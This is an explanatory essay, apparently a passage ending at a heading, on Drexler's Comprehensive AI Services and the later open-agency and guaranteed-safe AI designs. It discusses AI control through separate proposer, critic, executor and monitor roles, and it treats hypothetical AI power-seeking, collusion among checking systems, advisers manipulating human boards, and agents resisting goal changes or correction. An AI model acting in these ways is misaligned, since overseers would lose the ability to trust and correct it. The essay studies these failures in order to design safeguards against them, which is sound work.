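# From Comprehensive AI Services to open agency and guaranteed-safe AI designs

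## What did the 2019 report propose, and which designs followed?

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is a model of advanced artificial intelligence that K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work in nanotechnology, published in January 2019 at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In this model, intelligence is spread across many AI systems rather than held in a single machine. Each system performs a defined task for a person or another system, and the collection is generally intelligent because some of the systems build new ones.

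From late 2022, Drexler and other researchers used parts of the idea in designs for "open agencies", organisations of AI systems and people in which proposing, evaluating, executing and monitoring plans are separate roles. David Dalrymple, who publishes as "davidad", added the requirement that a plan pass a mathematical check before anyone uses it. This work grew into a family of designs called guaranteed-safe AI.

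### The picture Drexler opposed

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) set out to replace a scenario that his Oxford colleague Nick Bostrom had popularized in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In this scenario, roughly, developers build an AI system that is good at AI research. The system improves itself, which makes it better at improving itself further, and before long it outperforms people and their institutions. It also has a goal, and almost any open-ended goal gives such a system reasons to protect itself, make itself smarter and acquire resources, because these help with nearly everything. In an example that Drexler takes from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, a system asked to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap test subjects, since nothing in the request rules that out.

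A system of this kind is a unitary agent, which holds goals, makes plans and acts on them itself. Drexler accepts that people could build one, but he disputes that superintelligence has to take that form. He thinks researchers carried that assumption over from human beings, in whom learning, wanting and acting all happen in one brain.

His example is the word "intelligent". We call a child intelligent because the child learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because the expert already performs well. The two abilities are hard to separate in people, but machine learning routinely separates them. A training process does the learning, and the product that developers release can be software that no longer learns.

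### The main claims

Drexler begins by arguing that if AI keeps advancing, it will eventually automate any task that people do, including AI research, and that progress will speed up along the way. AI research divides into jobs such as designing chips, building benchmarks and searching for better network architectures, and none of these jobs needs a system that can do everything. By 2017 researchers had already used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to find neural-network designs that outperformed human ones. If the other jobs are automated in the same way, AI tools will be used to build better AI tools, without any agent having to rewrite itself.

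The model becomes general when its services include developing new services. Drexler equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and a pool of development services can have that ability even if no single service does. In a 2018 talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said that the C in CAIS serves the same purpose as the G in AGI (artificial general intelligence). He avoided the term "AGI" because it makes people think of an agent.

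The report also keeps development separate from use. A translation system, for example, does not need to contain the systems that develop AI. Drexler takes the self-driving car as his model. An individual car does not learn from its own trips, but sends its experience to a central developer, who trains a new version on the experience of the whole fleet and tests it before release. People can therefore look for faults in what the system has learned before it is put to use.

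The tasks are bounded, with limits on time, resources and scope. Translation is again the standard example, since the job ends once the text is translated. A superb translator might know a great deal of chemistry, history and psychology, but would use it only to translate the next sentence. Drexler also argues that developers who optimise a system for a task remove whatever the task does not need, so its components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This holds only to the extent that the task is bounded. In the 2018 talk, Drexler conceded that a reinforcement learner with open internet access and instructions to maximise money could produce some nasty scenarios.

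Drexler expects neural networks to remain opaque, but argues that people can still understand and control a system of them by monitoring and restricting what passes between its components. A component cannot pass on information that it never had. Requests between components can also reveal problems. A service that organises food production would normally call on services for cooking and delivery, so a call to one that synthesises neurotoxins can trigger an alarm even if nobody understands how the networks work internally.

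Critics had complained that dividing a general AI into specialised parts would take a lot of extra work. Drexler replies in chapter 15 that developers build vision, speech and planning components separately and then join them, rather than dividing a whole system, so the structure takes no extra work. This was a fair description of AI engineering in the 2010s, but the reply holds only as long as developers keep building systems this way.

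If all this holds, there seems little reason to build a unitary agent. Drexler argues this most directly in Chapter 12, where he says that services could do anything useful that such an agent could, and that developers can test services separately, set them to compete and have independent systems criticise their work. He also warns that services that can build anything can build a dangerous agent, and he expects somebody to build AGI unless others actively prevent it. He hopes that by then people will have superintelligent security services to contain it. Other risks he lists are misuse, addictive products and the chance that interacting services start to behave like an agent that nobody designed.

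### Forecast and recommendation

Drexler offers the model both as a description of where AI is going and as advice on how to build it, and in chapter 4 he treats the close fit between the two as good news. But the description could be wrong even if the advice is good, and vice versa.

Drexler forecasts that AI will automate AI research piece by piece, that services will spread to nearly every task, that developers will continue to build systems from specialised components, and that senior decision-makers will keep strategic choices for themselves. He recommends that developers deliberately stick to this pattern, give proposers and critics opposing goals, and write guidelines that maintain the pattern. Bounded tasks and the separation of development from use are both forecasts and recommendations, since Drexler regards them as normal practice and wants them to stay normal. His transparency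 claim is about what is possible. He says that listing control measures does not establish that any of them is necessary or sufficient.

Drexler's most important claim is that broad superintelligent services "will (or readily could)" come before superintelligent agents. The forecast might turn out false even if this order remains possible, so a reader who rejects the forecast can still keep the report's advice. But the advice then loses much of its appeal, which was that safety would take little extra effort because the industry was already heading that way.

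### Engineering design, subtask by subtask

Chapter 26 contains the report's most concrete design. Drexler chose engineering because it looks like a hard case for his proposal. A useful design system has to model the physical world, make plans and talk to people, the same abilities that the dangerous agent has in the standard story. Drexler divides the work as follows.

| Subtask | Receives | Returns |
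|---|---|---|
| Conversation with the client | Speech, sketches, gestures, references to earlier designs | An informal description of what the client wants |
| Specification | The informal description | Formal objectives and constraints, which the client can refine over several rounds |
| Generating and testing | The specification, unstated general constraints, earlier designs | Candidate designs, simulated and scored |
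| Shared library | Novel designs | Indexed, generalised versions for later reuse |
| Screening and deployment | Competing finished designs | Designs fit for use, and experience of how they perform |
| Developing the design system | Advances in basic AI, experience from use | Upgraded components |

Suppose a town wants a footbridge. Someone explains that two prams must be able to pass each other and that the river floods. The specification component turns this into widths, loads and clearances. The core of the system then generates bridge designs, simulates them and discards most of them, and people choose from the rest. No component has the job of improving itself or of steering the world towards some preferred state. Involving the townspeople doesn't hold the process back, because its purpose is to find out what they want and supply it.

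Drexler argues that replacing all this machinery with one clever agent would not remove the complexity, because the agent would have to do the same things internally, and "hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away". That seems right about complexity, but it does less to settle the question of safety. Most of the superhuman ability sits in the generate-and-test core, so the argument depends on that core only searching through designs. Drexler points to selection pressure here as well, arguing that off-task activity uses resources and developers will weed it out. He acknowledges that human oversight does not stop people from approving things that harm them, and that systems competing for customers may learn to produce designs that are more appealing than effective.

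Much of this architecture had already appeared in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015). That paper assumed a grimmer situation, in which opaque AI systems were about to improve themselves rapidly, there was strong pressure to use them, and the control problem had no full solution. Drexler proposed having a powerful AI system rewrite an AI system and scoring the result by how short its description is (MDL stands for "minimum description length"), provided it can still learn a set of test subjects from suitable lessons. Vocabulary and plans about the outside world lengthen the description without improving the ability to learn, so the shortest learner should lack them. Developers would then teach each copy one specialty from material they have audited, and could restart it from a saved state for every task so that it keeps nothing from earlier tasks. The appendix combines such specialists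 into an engineering system. A "chat-and-sketch bot" talks to the client, a specification generator writes the formal description, generators propose designs, evaluators score them with the help of a simulation server, and a curator files the good ones in a catalogue. Drexler warned that this does not ensure safety, because safe specialists could still combine into a system with effectively unconstrained abilities.

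### The later designs and where they came from

Human organisations have long given the jobs of proposing, criticising and executing to different people, so a later design can resemble the 2019 report without being derived from it. The report itself builds on earlier ideas, which Drexler admits in the preface he made little effort to credit. Prompted by readers, Scott Alexander (2019) identified two likely sources in *Book Review: Reframing Superintelligence*: Robin Hanson's expectation of many AI systems instead of one, and an older debate about "tool AI", meaning software that answers questions without acting. Good evidence that a later design derives from the report is a statement by the design's author, a citation, or a shared author or institute. The amount of such evidence varies a good deal among the later designs.

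- 20 December 2022: davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, separated learning about the world from planning and from acting, and added formal checking of the plans. He wrote under the post that he found Drexler's arguments about collusion convincing. He also described several components as "AI services", and worked at the same Oxford institute.
- 22 February 2023: Drexler posted *The Open Agency Model*, in which AI models propose plans, critics help to select among them and task-focused agents act. The author is the same and so is the opponent, the unitary agent, although Drexler does not name the 2019 report in the text.
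- Later in 2023: Drexler published an article on "role architectures", in which language models fill the various roles, and then a retrospective that reconsiders the 2019 report in the light of those models. The retrospective is the plainest link between his old work and his new.
- 20 December 2023: *Gaia Network*, a proposal for an incremental route to davidad's architecture, declared its debt to him in the opening lines. Its tie to Drexler is second-hand.
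- 1 February 2024: a link to davidad's *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, appeared on the forum LessWrong. In March he added a note to his 2022 post, calling it largely outdated by the new document but adding that he still considered Safeguarded AI to be an open agency architecture.
- 17 May 2024: Joar Skalse posted *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* on LessWrong. Davidad is a co-author, which connects the paper firmly to his architecture and only loosely to the 2019 report.

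The idea of open agency most likely passed between colleagues before either Drexler or davidad published it under that name. Davidad's architecture appeared two months before Drexler's open agency post, which by itself would suggest that Drexler borrowed from davidad. However, davidad's remark about collusion suggests that he borrowed from Drexler, who had already made that argument in chapter 20 of the report. LessWrong's topic page *Open Agency Architecture* credits the proposal to both men, among others.

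Guaranteed-safe AI takes its division of labour partly from Drexler, but its formal checking has a different origin. Drexler argued in 2019 that developers can keep a system to its task without formally specifying the task, citing translation as evidence. Davidad made formal specification central. He acknowledged that his approach strongly resembled the computer scientist Stuart Russell's work on provably beneficial AI, and said he had come to share Russell's view that a model of the world could be accurate enough to make proofs about it worthwhile.

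Forum categories are much weaker evidence. The EA Forum's page *Comprehensive AI services* lists Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Decomposing Agency*, from July 2024, which shows that the subjects are similar. In the 2015 report, Drexler thanked Cotton-Barratt for conversations, so some influence is plausible, but an acknowledgement nine years earlier does not show that the essay developed from Drexler's work.

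### Five objections

The later designs had to meet five objections, some of them to the 2019 report and some to the designs themselves.

- General-purpose models: a single trained model can now do many of the jobs that Drexler had expected separate systems to do, and Richard Ngo, in a comment that Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 208*, said that he expected general AI to be unified and not modular.
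- Collusion: AI systems that people rely on to check one another might cooperate to deceive those people.
- Unreadable reasoning: an AI system can hand over a clear written plan while the reasoning behind it stays inside a network that nobody can read.
- A dangerous general intelligence inside one component: the objection that davidad anticipated from Soares was that splitting AI into services either loses the heart of intelligence or leaves one part with enough of it to bring back the whole alignment problem.
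- Competition from unitary agents: if services accomplish less than an agent would, Alexander wrote, there will be pressure to build the agent eventually, whereas Drexler argues in chapter 27 that leaders have little to gain by handing over strategic decisions.

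## How did general-purpose models change the services idea?

A month after Drexler's report came out in January 2019, OpenAI published the first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. Its successors can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions after a single course of training. Drexler had expected separate systems to do these jobs, and wrote in Chapter 38 that generality in AI systems is "a challenge, not a default".

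### Barnett's objection

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, who still agreed with much of the report, argued that it had missed foundation models. A foundation model is a large network that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to particular jobs. They often adapt it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on examples of the job. Fine-tuning takes much less compute than the original training.

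Barnett understood the report to say that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, using as little computing power as the task allows. On this reading, automation would spread slowly from tasks that need little computing power to those that need more. He granted that Drexler may not have meant this, and chapter 39 does mention fine-tuning an existing service for a similar task. But that chapter assumes a large stock of fairly narrow networks, whereas Barnett's own account starts with one general network.

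He explains the difference with invented prices. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to automate any one task. Ten tasks then cost $10 trillion, and companies automate the most profitable ones first. Suppose instead that a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but all ten together cost only $1.009 trillion. In that case, companies automate very little before the general model exists and a great deal soon afterwards.

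Barnett himself says it is debatable how sudden this would be, because generality comes in degrees. GPT-3 was more general than GPT-2, and GPT-4 was more general still. He guessed that a model able to automate almost everything would need 100,000 to 10 billion times the training computation of one that could barely automate a few valuable tasks.

Barnett also expected a handful of firms to supply the foundation models, since few can afford to train one. This goes beyond the report but doesn't contradict it, because Chapter 34 allows for strong centralisation. One commenter also remembered Drexler saying that he could easily imagine all the services being housed on one floor of DeepMind's building. A more awkward consequence is that most AI systems would be built on the same few models and could inherit the same faults.

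Barnett still expected some specialisation, because general models cost more to run. A company that has fine-tuned a model for translation has a reason to shrink it until it does little else. An AI chief executive, though, might need to stay general regardless of cost.

Barnett had credited Drexler with predicting that there would be millions of AIs and not one huge system acting as a unit. A commenter called this prediction false because copies of GPT-4 have the same training, the same memories and largely the same values, with no factions among them. The commenter added that Drexler's opponents had always expected an AI to copy itself, so a million copies of one model hardly count as a million AIs. Barnett answered that GPT-4 was a bounded service which did not plot with its copies to achieve long-term goals, and that human assistants can be generalists while human labour stays divided.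 The commenter attributed this to business strategy and expected language models to become agents.

The commenter was talking about what the systems are made of, while Barnett was talking about what people use them for. The commenter said that millions of different fine-tuned versions of the biggest models, owned by different companies, would look more like Drexler's forecast, but saw no sign of that in 2023.

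### Drexler's own review

Drexler reviewed the report chapter by chapter in 2023. He thought its abstract model fitted reality quite well, although the technology had turned out very differently from anything he had anticipated.

| Claim in 2019 | Drexler's comment in 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI can speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself | Holds: developers use language models to produce training data for language models |
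| Learning is separate from performing | Holds more clearly than before: language models learn a great deal without acting at all |
| A system can know a lot and still stick to a narrow task | Holds: training and prompts keep models on task, in a "flawed, but bounded" way |
| AI can learn to predict what people approve of | "This has happened" |
| Specialised systems will provide specialised services | Unexpected: one general technology provides many different services |
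| A system of services is not an agent with a single goal | Holds in the abstract, but language models could readily act out the worst kinds of agent |
| Unitary agents offer no compelling value | He still thinks so, but they may be easier to build than he had thought, and somebody probably will build them |
| Unitary agents are more complex to build than services | Language models "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut this |
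| Services carry serious risks of their own | These risks are now more concrete and urgent |

Some of these verdicts are easier to accept than others. Anyone can ask a language model whether people would approve of a plan and compare its answer with their own. But Drexler gives no example to support the claim that people can control a system whose components are opaque. He writes only that current applications are consistent with it.

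He also skips chapters 26 to 37 as outside the article's focus or too forward-looking, including chapter 29, which forecasts that superintelligent services would, or readily could, come before superintelligent agents. He therefore never assesses this forecast directly. His closest comment is on chapter 12, where he says that general agents may be more directly accessible than he had believed, which counts against the forecast.

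The concession about complexity matters most for the services idea. Drexler had argued that an agent needs the same machinery as a set of services. In chapter 13 he added that someone must also combine that machinery in one system, and he saw little benefit in doing so. Language models showed that developers don't have to combine it by hand. They train one network to predict text, and in the process the network learns translation, programming and many other skills.

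I think "not decisively" is fair, because chapter 13 also argued that an agent that does everything needs goals that lead it to do all the useful tasks and no harmful ones, which is harder than setting limits for a single job. Making general ability easier to obtain doesn't solve that problem, and Drexler even found a new form of it. In his view, a language model that hasn't been trained for chat has no goals of its own, but its training data includes many stories about schemers and power-hungry machines, and a prompt can make it play one.

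### One model in many roles

In his March 2023 article on role architectures, Drexler revised the services idea by treating a service as a role rather than a specialised model. A role is a defined job with its own instructions, inputs and permitted actions. One general model can fill many roles, so an open agency can divide proposing, evaluating and executing without needing a different network for each.

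Take a university library that has to spend less on journals. The library might use a single model, with the same weights throughout, in the following way. (The example is invented.)

| Role | Instructions | Can see | Can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Suggest subscriptions to cancel, with reasons | Prices, download counts, savings target | Write a proposal |
| Critic | Look for cancellations the library would regret | The proposal, the same figures, past complaints | Write comments |
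| Executor | Cancel the titles on the approved list | The approved list, publishers' addresses | Send up to ten cancellation notices a week |

The proposer's list includes a botany journal that nobody has downloaded since autumn. The critic finds an old complaint showing that a field course uses the journal every spring. A librarian takes it off the list and approves the rest. The executor sends ten notices, and the librarian waits to see whether anyone complains before allowing ten more. Each role starts from a blank conversation, so the critic sees the proposal but none of the exchanges that led to it.

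The prompt assigns the model its job, and ordinary software enforces the limits by giving only the executor an email account. The software matters more, because a model prompted to act as a critic can still write a good cancellation notice but has no account to send it from.

This is a different kind of safety from the one in the 2019 report, where a component optimised for one task was supposed to lose whatever that task did not need. A general model used as a critic retains what it learned about chemistry, programming and how to deceive people. Restricting what it sees also achieves less than it would with a narrow component, because its training already covered much of what people have written. And because the critic is a copy of the proposer, it may make the same mistakes.

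Drexler acknowledges that the models are unreliable. He had seen Microsoft's Bing chatbot misbehave in its "Sydney" persona and users talk ChatGPT out of its rules, and he blamed much of this on offering one system to the whole public for every purpose. Acceptable behaviour is easier to get in one role, with known inputs, than in every situation a member of the public can devise. He also wants no single proposal or action to carry high stakes, and wants people to carry out plans in steps they can review. The library's ten notices a week are a small example of this.

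He prefers episodic tasks, in which each run starts from the same fixed model and keeps no memory of earlier runs. Some jobs need lasting memory. For instance, an engineering system might add its designs to a shared library. In those cases he wants people to be able to read and audit the stored material, though he admits that this may make the system somewhat less capable.

Drexler argues for keeping separate roles even when one model can do everything, because roles make a system more transparent and safer, and the model can fill them all and even help design them. Two similar roles may differ only in their prompts, and an extra check takes computing time instead of another person's salary. The "bitter lesson" of machine learning is that simple, general methods tend to beat elaborate hand-built ones. Drexler says this lesson concerns how to build models, and that a universal model can still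 be given different prompts for different roles.

This is a good argument that developers can use roles without giving up much. But it gives them less reason to do so than the old argument did, because in 2019 they supposedly had no other way to get broad abilities.

### The case for cheap specialists

By June 2025 Drexler was again arguing for specialised models, this time on grounds of cost. In Drexler's *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), a large general model specialises as the orchestrator, working out what a job requires and delegating the parts, while smaller models supply detailed knowledge and handle most of the workload.

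The argument starts from the cost of training. Let N be the number of parameters in a model (the adjustable numbers that training sets), D the amount of text it trains on and C the cost of training. Cost grows roughly with N × D. The best amount of text grows in proportion to the size of the model, so

C ∝ N × D and D ∝ N, which gives C ∝ N².

A model one-tenth the size costs about one-hundredth as much to train. The budget for one model with 500 billion parameters could pay for 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion. Together, the smaller models would have 10 to 100 times as many parameters for storing knowledge as the large one. Drexler estimates that small models also produce 10 to 100 times as much output per dollar when run.

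The arithmetic is correct, but the saving is smaller than it looks. By the same formula, the 100 models need ten times as much training text in total as the one large model. Each also has to learn grammar, arithmetic and common sense separately, which is the duplication Barnett complained about. Drexler notes that fine-tuning avoids some of the costs of specialisation. But if developers fine-tune 100 specialists from one base model, they are doing what Barnett described, and comparing training budgets is no longer very informative. The specialists would still cost less to run, and Barnett had already expected specialisation at that stage.

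Drexler admits that specialisation had produced limited results by 2025. He blames the difficulty of obtaining expertise and coordinating specialist models. A good cardiology model needs cardiologists, who rarely know how to train models, to choose the data and judge the answers. Somebody also has to decide which specialist model gets which job and pass the context along. He expects AI assistants to take over much of this work.

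Drexler's best example is Biomni, a biomedical system from Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Some of the packages contain trained models, but Biomni is largely a general model using software and reference works, as a human biologist would. Drexler supports his claim that industry was rapidly adopting such designs with a footnote that Claude wrote from an OpenAI research report. He says he did not verify it and warns readers not to cite its details as facts. The cost argument therefore has little evidence from practice.

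His argument is stronger outside language, where tasks such as transcribing a phone call don't need a giant model. The strongest models for speech recognition have about 2 billion parameters or fewer, and those for robotic control have about 0.1 billion, while the largest language models have hundreds of billions or more.

### How leading systems are built in late 2026

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which 1,000 agents reproduced a formal, computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. All the agents ran an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, a general model, with general tools and a shared database. If specialised models were winning because they were cheaper, one would expect to find them in large technical projects like this one. A specialised model might well have been worthwhile here, since formal proof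 is a narrow field with its own languages.

Developers do save money by using smaller models. According to a developer guide from the vendor Noqta, in mid-2026 Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5, compared with $1 and $5 for the small Haiku 4.5. The guide recommends the cheaper models for frequent, simple calls. The tenfold price gap matches the bottom of Drexler's range, although price is only a rough measure of cost, so part of his argument holds up. But Haiku is still a general model, and developers who send it the easy work are dividing tasks by difficulty, whereas Drexler's specialists would divide them by subject.

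At least one deployment still uses separate specialist systems alongside general-purpose models. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* describes classifiers, AI systems that detect possible misuse in requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. When a classifier triggers, another general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5.

Specialised roles have done better than specialised models. Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* (2026) describes a coding tool in which a lead agent delegates research, debugging and building to other agents with different roles. In *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic describes selling one underlying model as two products. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos. The products differ in what they allow and to whom,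 much like Drexler's roles.

Some evidence also suggests that service-like arrangements work better. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they must deal with one another as long-lived peers with their own goals. A developer who cared only about getting the job done would therefore have a reason to choose the service-like arrangement.

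Other developments go against even the weaker idea. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) explains when developers should use fewer subagents and move their work into one main loop, so dividing the work is not always worthwhile. Noqta notes that Fable 5 can run for several days and carry context between sessions in files. This is very different from a model that starts afresh for each task, although people can still read the files, as Drexler wanted.

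Nearly all of this evidence concerns one company's products, and other firms may build theirs differently. Drexler could also reply that specialisation has moved inside the models. Chapter 38 of his report described a translation network whose internal "experts" came to handle different parts of the work during training. But those experts specialised in odd features of grammar and meaning, which do not correspond to jobs. A division of labour inside one network also does not give people separate services to test or restrict.

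### A weaker forecast

In 2019, Drexler predicted that developers would keep building broad systems out of specialised parts. He can now make only the weaker claim that they can easily divide a general model's work into specialised roles and will sometimes find it useful to do so. The 2025 essay argues again for the stronger claim, but the leading systems described here use general models of different sizes and prices for most of the work.

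This also reopens the dispute over whether dividing the work takes extra effort. Drexler's reply in 2019 depended on developers starting with the parts, but they now start with the general model. To divide the work, they have to write the separate prompts, withhold the email account and pay for the critic. A developer in a hurry can skip all of this and still have a system that does the job.

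## How does an open agency propose, evaluate and execute plans?

A developer who divides up a general model's work must decide which roles to create and what should pass between them. Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (February 2023) outlines an arrangement in which people set a goal and separate AI systems propose plans, criticise them, carry them out and monitor the results. Drexler never defines "open", but he contrasts these agencies with opaque agents, whose plans may be hidden.

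Drexler recommends this arrangement only for some tasks. One person can drive a car or play a board game, so a single AI agent may do either efficiently and without much danger. Building a factory or developing a drug takes many skills over a long period, and organisations that do such work already separate planning, management and auditing. Drexler thinks merging these jobs into one opaque process would be costly and, as he argued in 2019, would not really make anything simpler.

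### Developing a drug

Suppose a health charity wants a tablet that cures a disease caused by a parasitic worm. It has $40 million and six years to get the drug through a first trial in people. (The charity and its figures are invented.)

| Step | Input | Output | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | What the charity wants and can spend | A prompt for the planning models | The charity's staff |
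| Proposing | The prompt, with a new random seed each time | 300 draft plans | Planning models choose what to propose, and nobody is committed to any of it |
| Comparing | The drafts, the prompt, data on earlier drugs | A shortlist of six, with costs, benefits and risks | Critics reject and rank |
| Choosing | The shortlist and the critics' comments | One approved plan and money for its first stage | The charity's board |
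| Executing | One bounded task from the plan | Test results and a bill | An agent, within the limits of its task |
| Monitoring | Results, spending, deadlines | Reports and suggested changes | Monitors raise problems, and the board changes the plan |

The prompt can be much longer than a sentence. Drexler mentions goals, budget constraints, and sketches or precedents that suggest what the plan should look like. The charity might attach the plan for an earlier tablet and add that the new one must survive a year in a hot storeroom. The most likely failure is that the client will leave out something important. If nobody mentions that many patients also take malaria drugs, the planners may propose a compound that is dangerous to take with them. As a partial remedy, Chapter 26 of the 2019 report suggests using AI models that predict human approval to fill in concerns the client forgot, and having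 the system ask questions before it designs anything.

The planners are generative models, which give different answers to the same prompt when the random seed changes. One draft reuses a cattle drug, another screens 50,000 known compounds, and another designs a molecule to block an enzyme that the worm needs. The agency loses little by discarding most of these drafts, because nobody has acted on them yet. But a new seed doesn't guarantee a new idea, and planners trained on the same literature may all miss the same option. Drexler asks for diverse planners but doesn't say how to measure their diversity.

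The critics look for faults, and Drexler considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection. (Whether a clear explanation shows what the planner is really up to is a separate problem.) They also advise the board, which gives them an opportunity to manipulate it. Drexler had dealt with this in chapter 25 of the 2019 report. Let p be the probability that the board accepts a plan, V the value of the result if it does, and V₀ the value of whatever happens otherwise. An adviser that developers reward for the eventual result will try to maximise

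p × V + (1 − p) × V₀.

The adviser can raise its score by finding a better plan, which raises V, or by persuading the board to accept the plan it has, which raises p. Suppose the cattle drug is worth 10 and the fallback 4. With an honest summary, the board accepts half the time and the adviser scores 7 on average. With a rosy summary, the board accepts nine times in ten and the adviser averages 9.4. Drexler proposes rewarding the adviser for V alone, the value of the result given that the board accepts. Both summaries then score 10, so the adviser gains nothing from the rosy one.

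The solution works only if developers score advice this way, and competition for customers may push them to reward seductive advice instead. Drexler also preferred advisers to offer several options with different trade-offs, leaving out any option that another beats in every respect. The board might then see a cheap drug that cures 70% of patients alongside an expensive one that cures 95%.

In February 2023, it was unclear who would make the final choice. Drexler wrote that critics "help select proposals", and one commenter, worried about speed, assumed that people would have to approve every decision. Another replied that an AI model of the users' preferences could evaluate the proposals. Drexler's *Role architectures*, published that March, says that "choice is a human function", with AI systems helping to evaluate and explain. This matters because a board that sees six plans can refuse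 them all, but it has no chance to do so if an AI predicts its choice instead. However, a board that cannot follow the biology will tend to approve whatever the critics rank first, so in practice the critics will decide.

The approved plan is then divided into bounded tasks. In the first, an agent buys 2,000 compounds and has a laboratory test them on worms in dishes, within ninety days and for no more than $400,000. One commenter saw a safeguard in the fact that this agent did not write the plan, since a planner with a hidden aim never gets to carry out its own plan. The safeguard is limited, because the planner can write its aim into instructions that an obedient executor will follow. Executors can also fail on their own, for instance by skipping the repeat measurements to meet the deadline. Chapter 28 of the 2019 report calls for strong human oversight of experiments on living subjects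 and of clinical use, which the law usually requires already. The agent therefore could not enrol patients without human approval.

After ninety days the monitors report that the best compound kills worms but damages liver cells. The planners receive a new prompt that includes this result, and the board picks a revised plan. The charity has lost $400,000 instead of $40 million. Drexler calls this approach fault-tolerant, and argues that it allows people to use AI systems that only "usually do approximately what humans intend". The approach is weaker when damage appears late or is irreversible. If a drug harms the liver only after two years of use, the monitors will not detect the harm within ninety days.

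### What the division is supposed to gain

Drexler sets out the contrast with a unitary agent under four headings.

| | Unitary agent | Open agency |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Inside the agent, and by default they include seeking power | People supply them as prompts |
| Plans | Inside the agent, possibly unreadable and in effect secret | Independent critics help to select them |
| Actions | The agent acts, possibly to overcome opposition | Various agents each take small steps |
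| Control | People confront a powerful agent that may deceive them | Independent monitors guide the revision of plans |

A commenter under the post called this comparison a straw man, arguing that general AI systems will probably have several components anyway and that it would be crazy to deploy an agent that did not write out its plans. The complaint has some force, because Drexler took the table's middle column from the usual account of how a unitary agent goes wrong, while the right-hand column describes an agency that is working as intended. A fairer table would add a column for an agency with careless critics and a board that approves every plan it receives.

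Drexler claims that an open agency improves corrigibility, which means how readily an AI system lets people correct it. Suppose a unitary agent has the goal of curing the worm disease and the charity wants it to work on malaria instead. The switch would set back the agent's present goal, so the agent has a reason to prevent it. In an open agency, the charity writes a new prompt. The planning model has no reason to resist, because the worm disease was only text in an earlier conversation.

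This is a good argument about models with no lasting goals, which is how Drexler saw language models before chat training. But he noted in a footnote to *Role architectures* that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to turn language models into assistants, could create strong and possibly perverse preferences. Models with such preferences might resist a new prompt.

The commenter who complained of a straw man pointed out that organisations defend their goals too. Corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies are all made of many parts, yet can be hard to redirect. Five years into its programme, the charity has a contract with a factory, a staff of worm specialists and donors who gave money for deworming. So even if a planning model can write an excellent malaria plan in minutes, the charity may still not adopt it.

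In a footnote to *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler (2025) also argued that corrigibility is "inherent, not a challenge", because sensible plans always include plans for revising them. This argument is incomplete, because a unitary agent also revises its plans all the time, and the worry is that it will resist a change of goal. Drexler lists new goals among the reasons for revision, but a provision in a plan helps only if whoever carries out the plan respects it.

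His scoring rule for advice even works against him here. If planners' scores depend on how well a plan turns out after the board accepts it, they may score higher with a plan that is hard to cancel. A ten-year factory lease, for example, makes the worm drug more likely to be finished. The charity would have to reward planners for proposing plans that it can easily cancel.

Bounded tasks also give an agent less reason to seek power. An agent that must reduce disease as far as possible can always use more money, laboratories and influence, but one that must test 2,000 compounds in ninety days has no use for a laboratory that opens in year three. Drexler (2026) added in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that optimising a bounded task means minimising the resources it consumes.

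A deadline alone doesn't achieve this, since extra resources might still raise the chance of success from 99% to 99.1%. The score also has to fall as the agent spends more. Suppose the agent gets 100 points multiplied by its chance of completing the tests correctly, minus one point for every $10,000 it spends. If its chance is already 95%, certainty would add only five points, so the agent has no reason to spend more than $50,000 to get it. This protects other people only if the score counts everything the agent uses. If the agent takes computing time from another laboratory without paying, that doesn't lower its score unless somebody designed the score to include it. The result is a small-scale version of Soares's example of the stolen resources.

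Another commenter expected "immense optimization pressure for getting a larger budget", even in an agency whose parts mostly behave well. A $60 million plan can promise more than a $40 million one. If the board prefers plans that promise more, developers will keep the planners that produce them, and spending will grow even though no model has the goal of acquiring money. Drexler had conceded something similar in chapter 19 of the 2019 report, where he wrote that goals like acquiring resources "naturally arise as tropisms". A tropism is a tendency without intent, like a plant's growth towards light. Limits on individual tasks do not stop this growth in spending, but the board would remove much of the pressure by setting the total budget before it reads any plans.

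### Could a unitary agent have the same limits?

The commenter who defended unitary agents said developers could also give them time and budget limits. That is correct, so much of the protection Drexler credits to agencies comes from these limits and doesn't require separate roles.

The roles still help tighten the limits. A unitary agent that takes on the whole drug programme has six years and $40 million, which gives it a lot of room to misbehave. Dividing the programme produces tasks limited to ninety days and $400,000. Ordinary software can enforce these limits, as in the library example, so the charity's payment system would refuse any payment larger than the task allows.

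But developers could also give a unitary agent small tasks one at a time and keep its money in a separate account. The commenter similarly said that developers could add human gatekeeping to either kind of system. If they also make the agent submit its plans to critics and wait for the board's decision, they have built an open agency in which one model fills most of the roles, which Drexler's description allows. The objection therefore weakens his sharp contrast between the two kinds of system much more than it weakens his advice, which developers could follow with either kind.

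### How much can people say by choosing?

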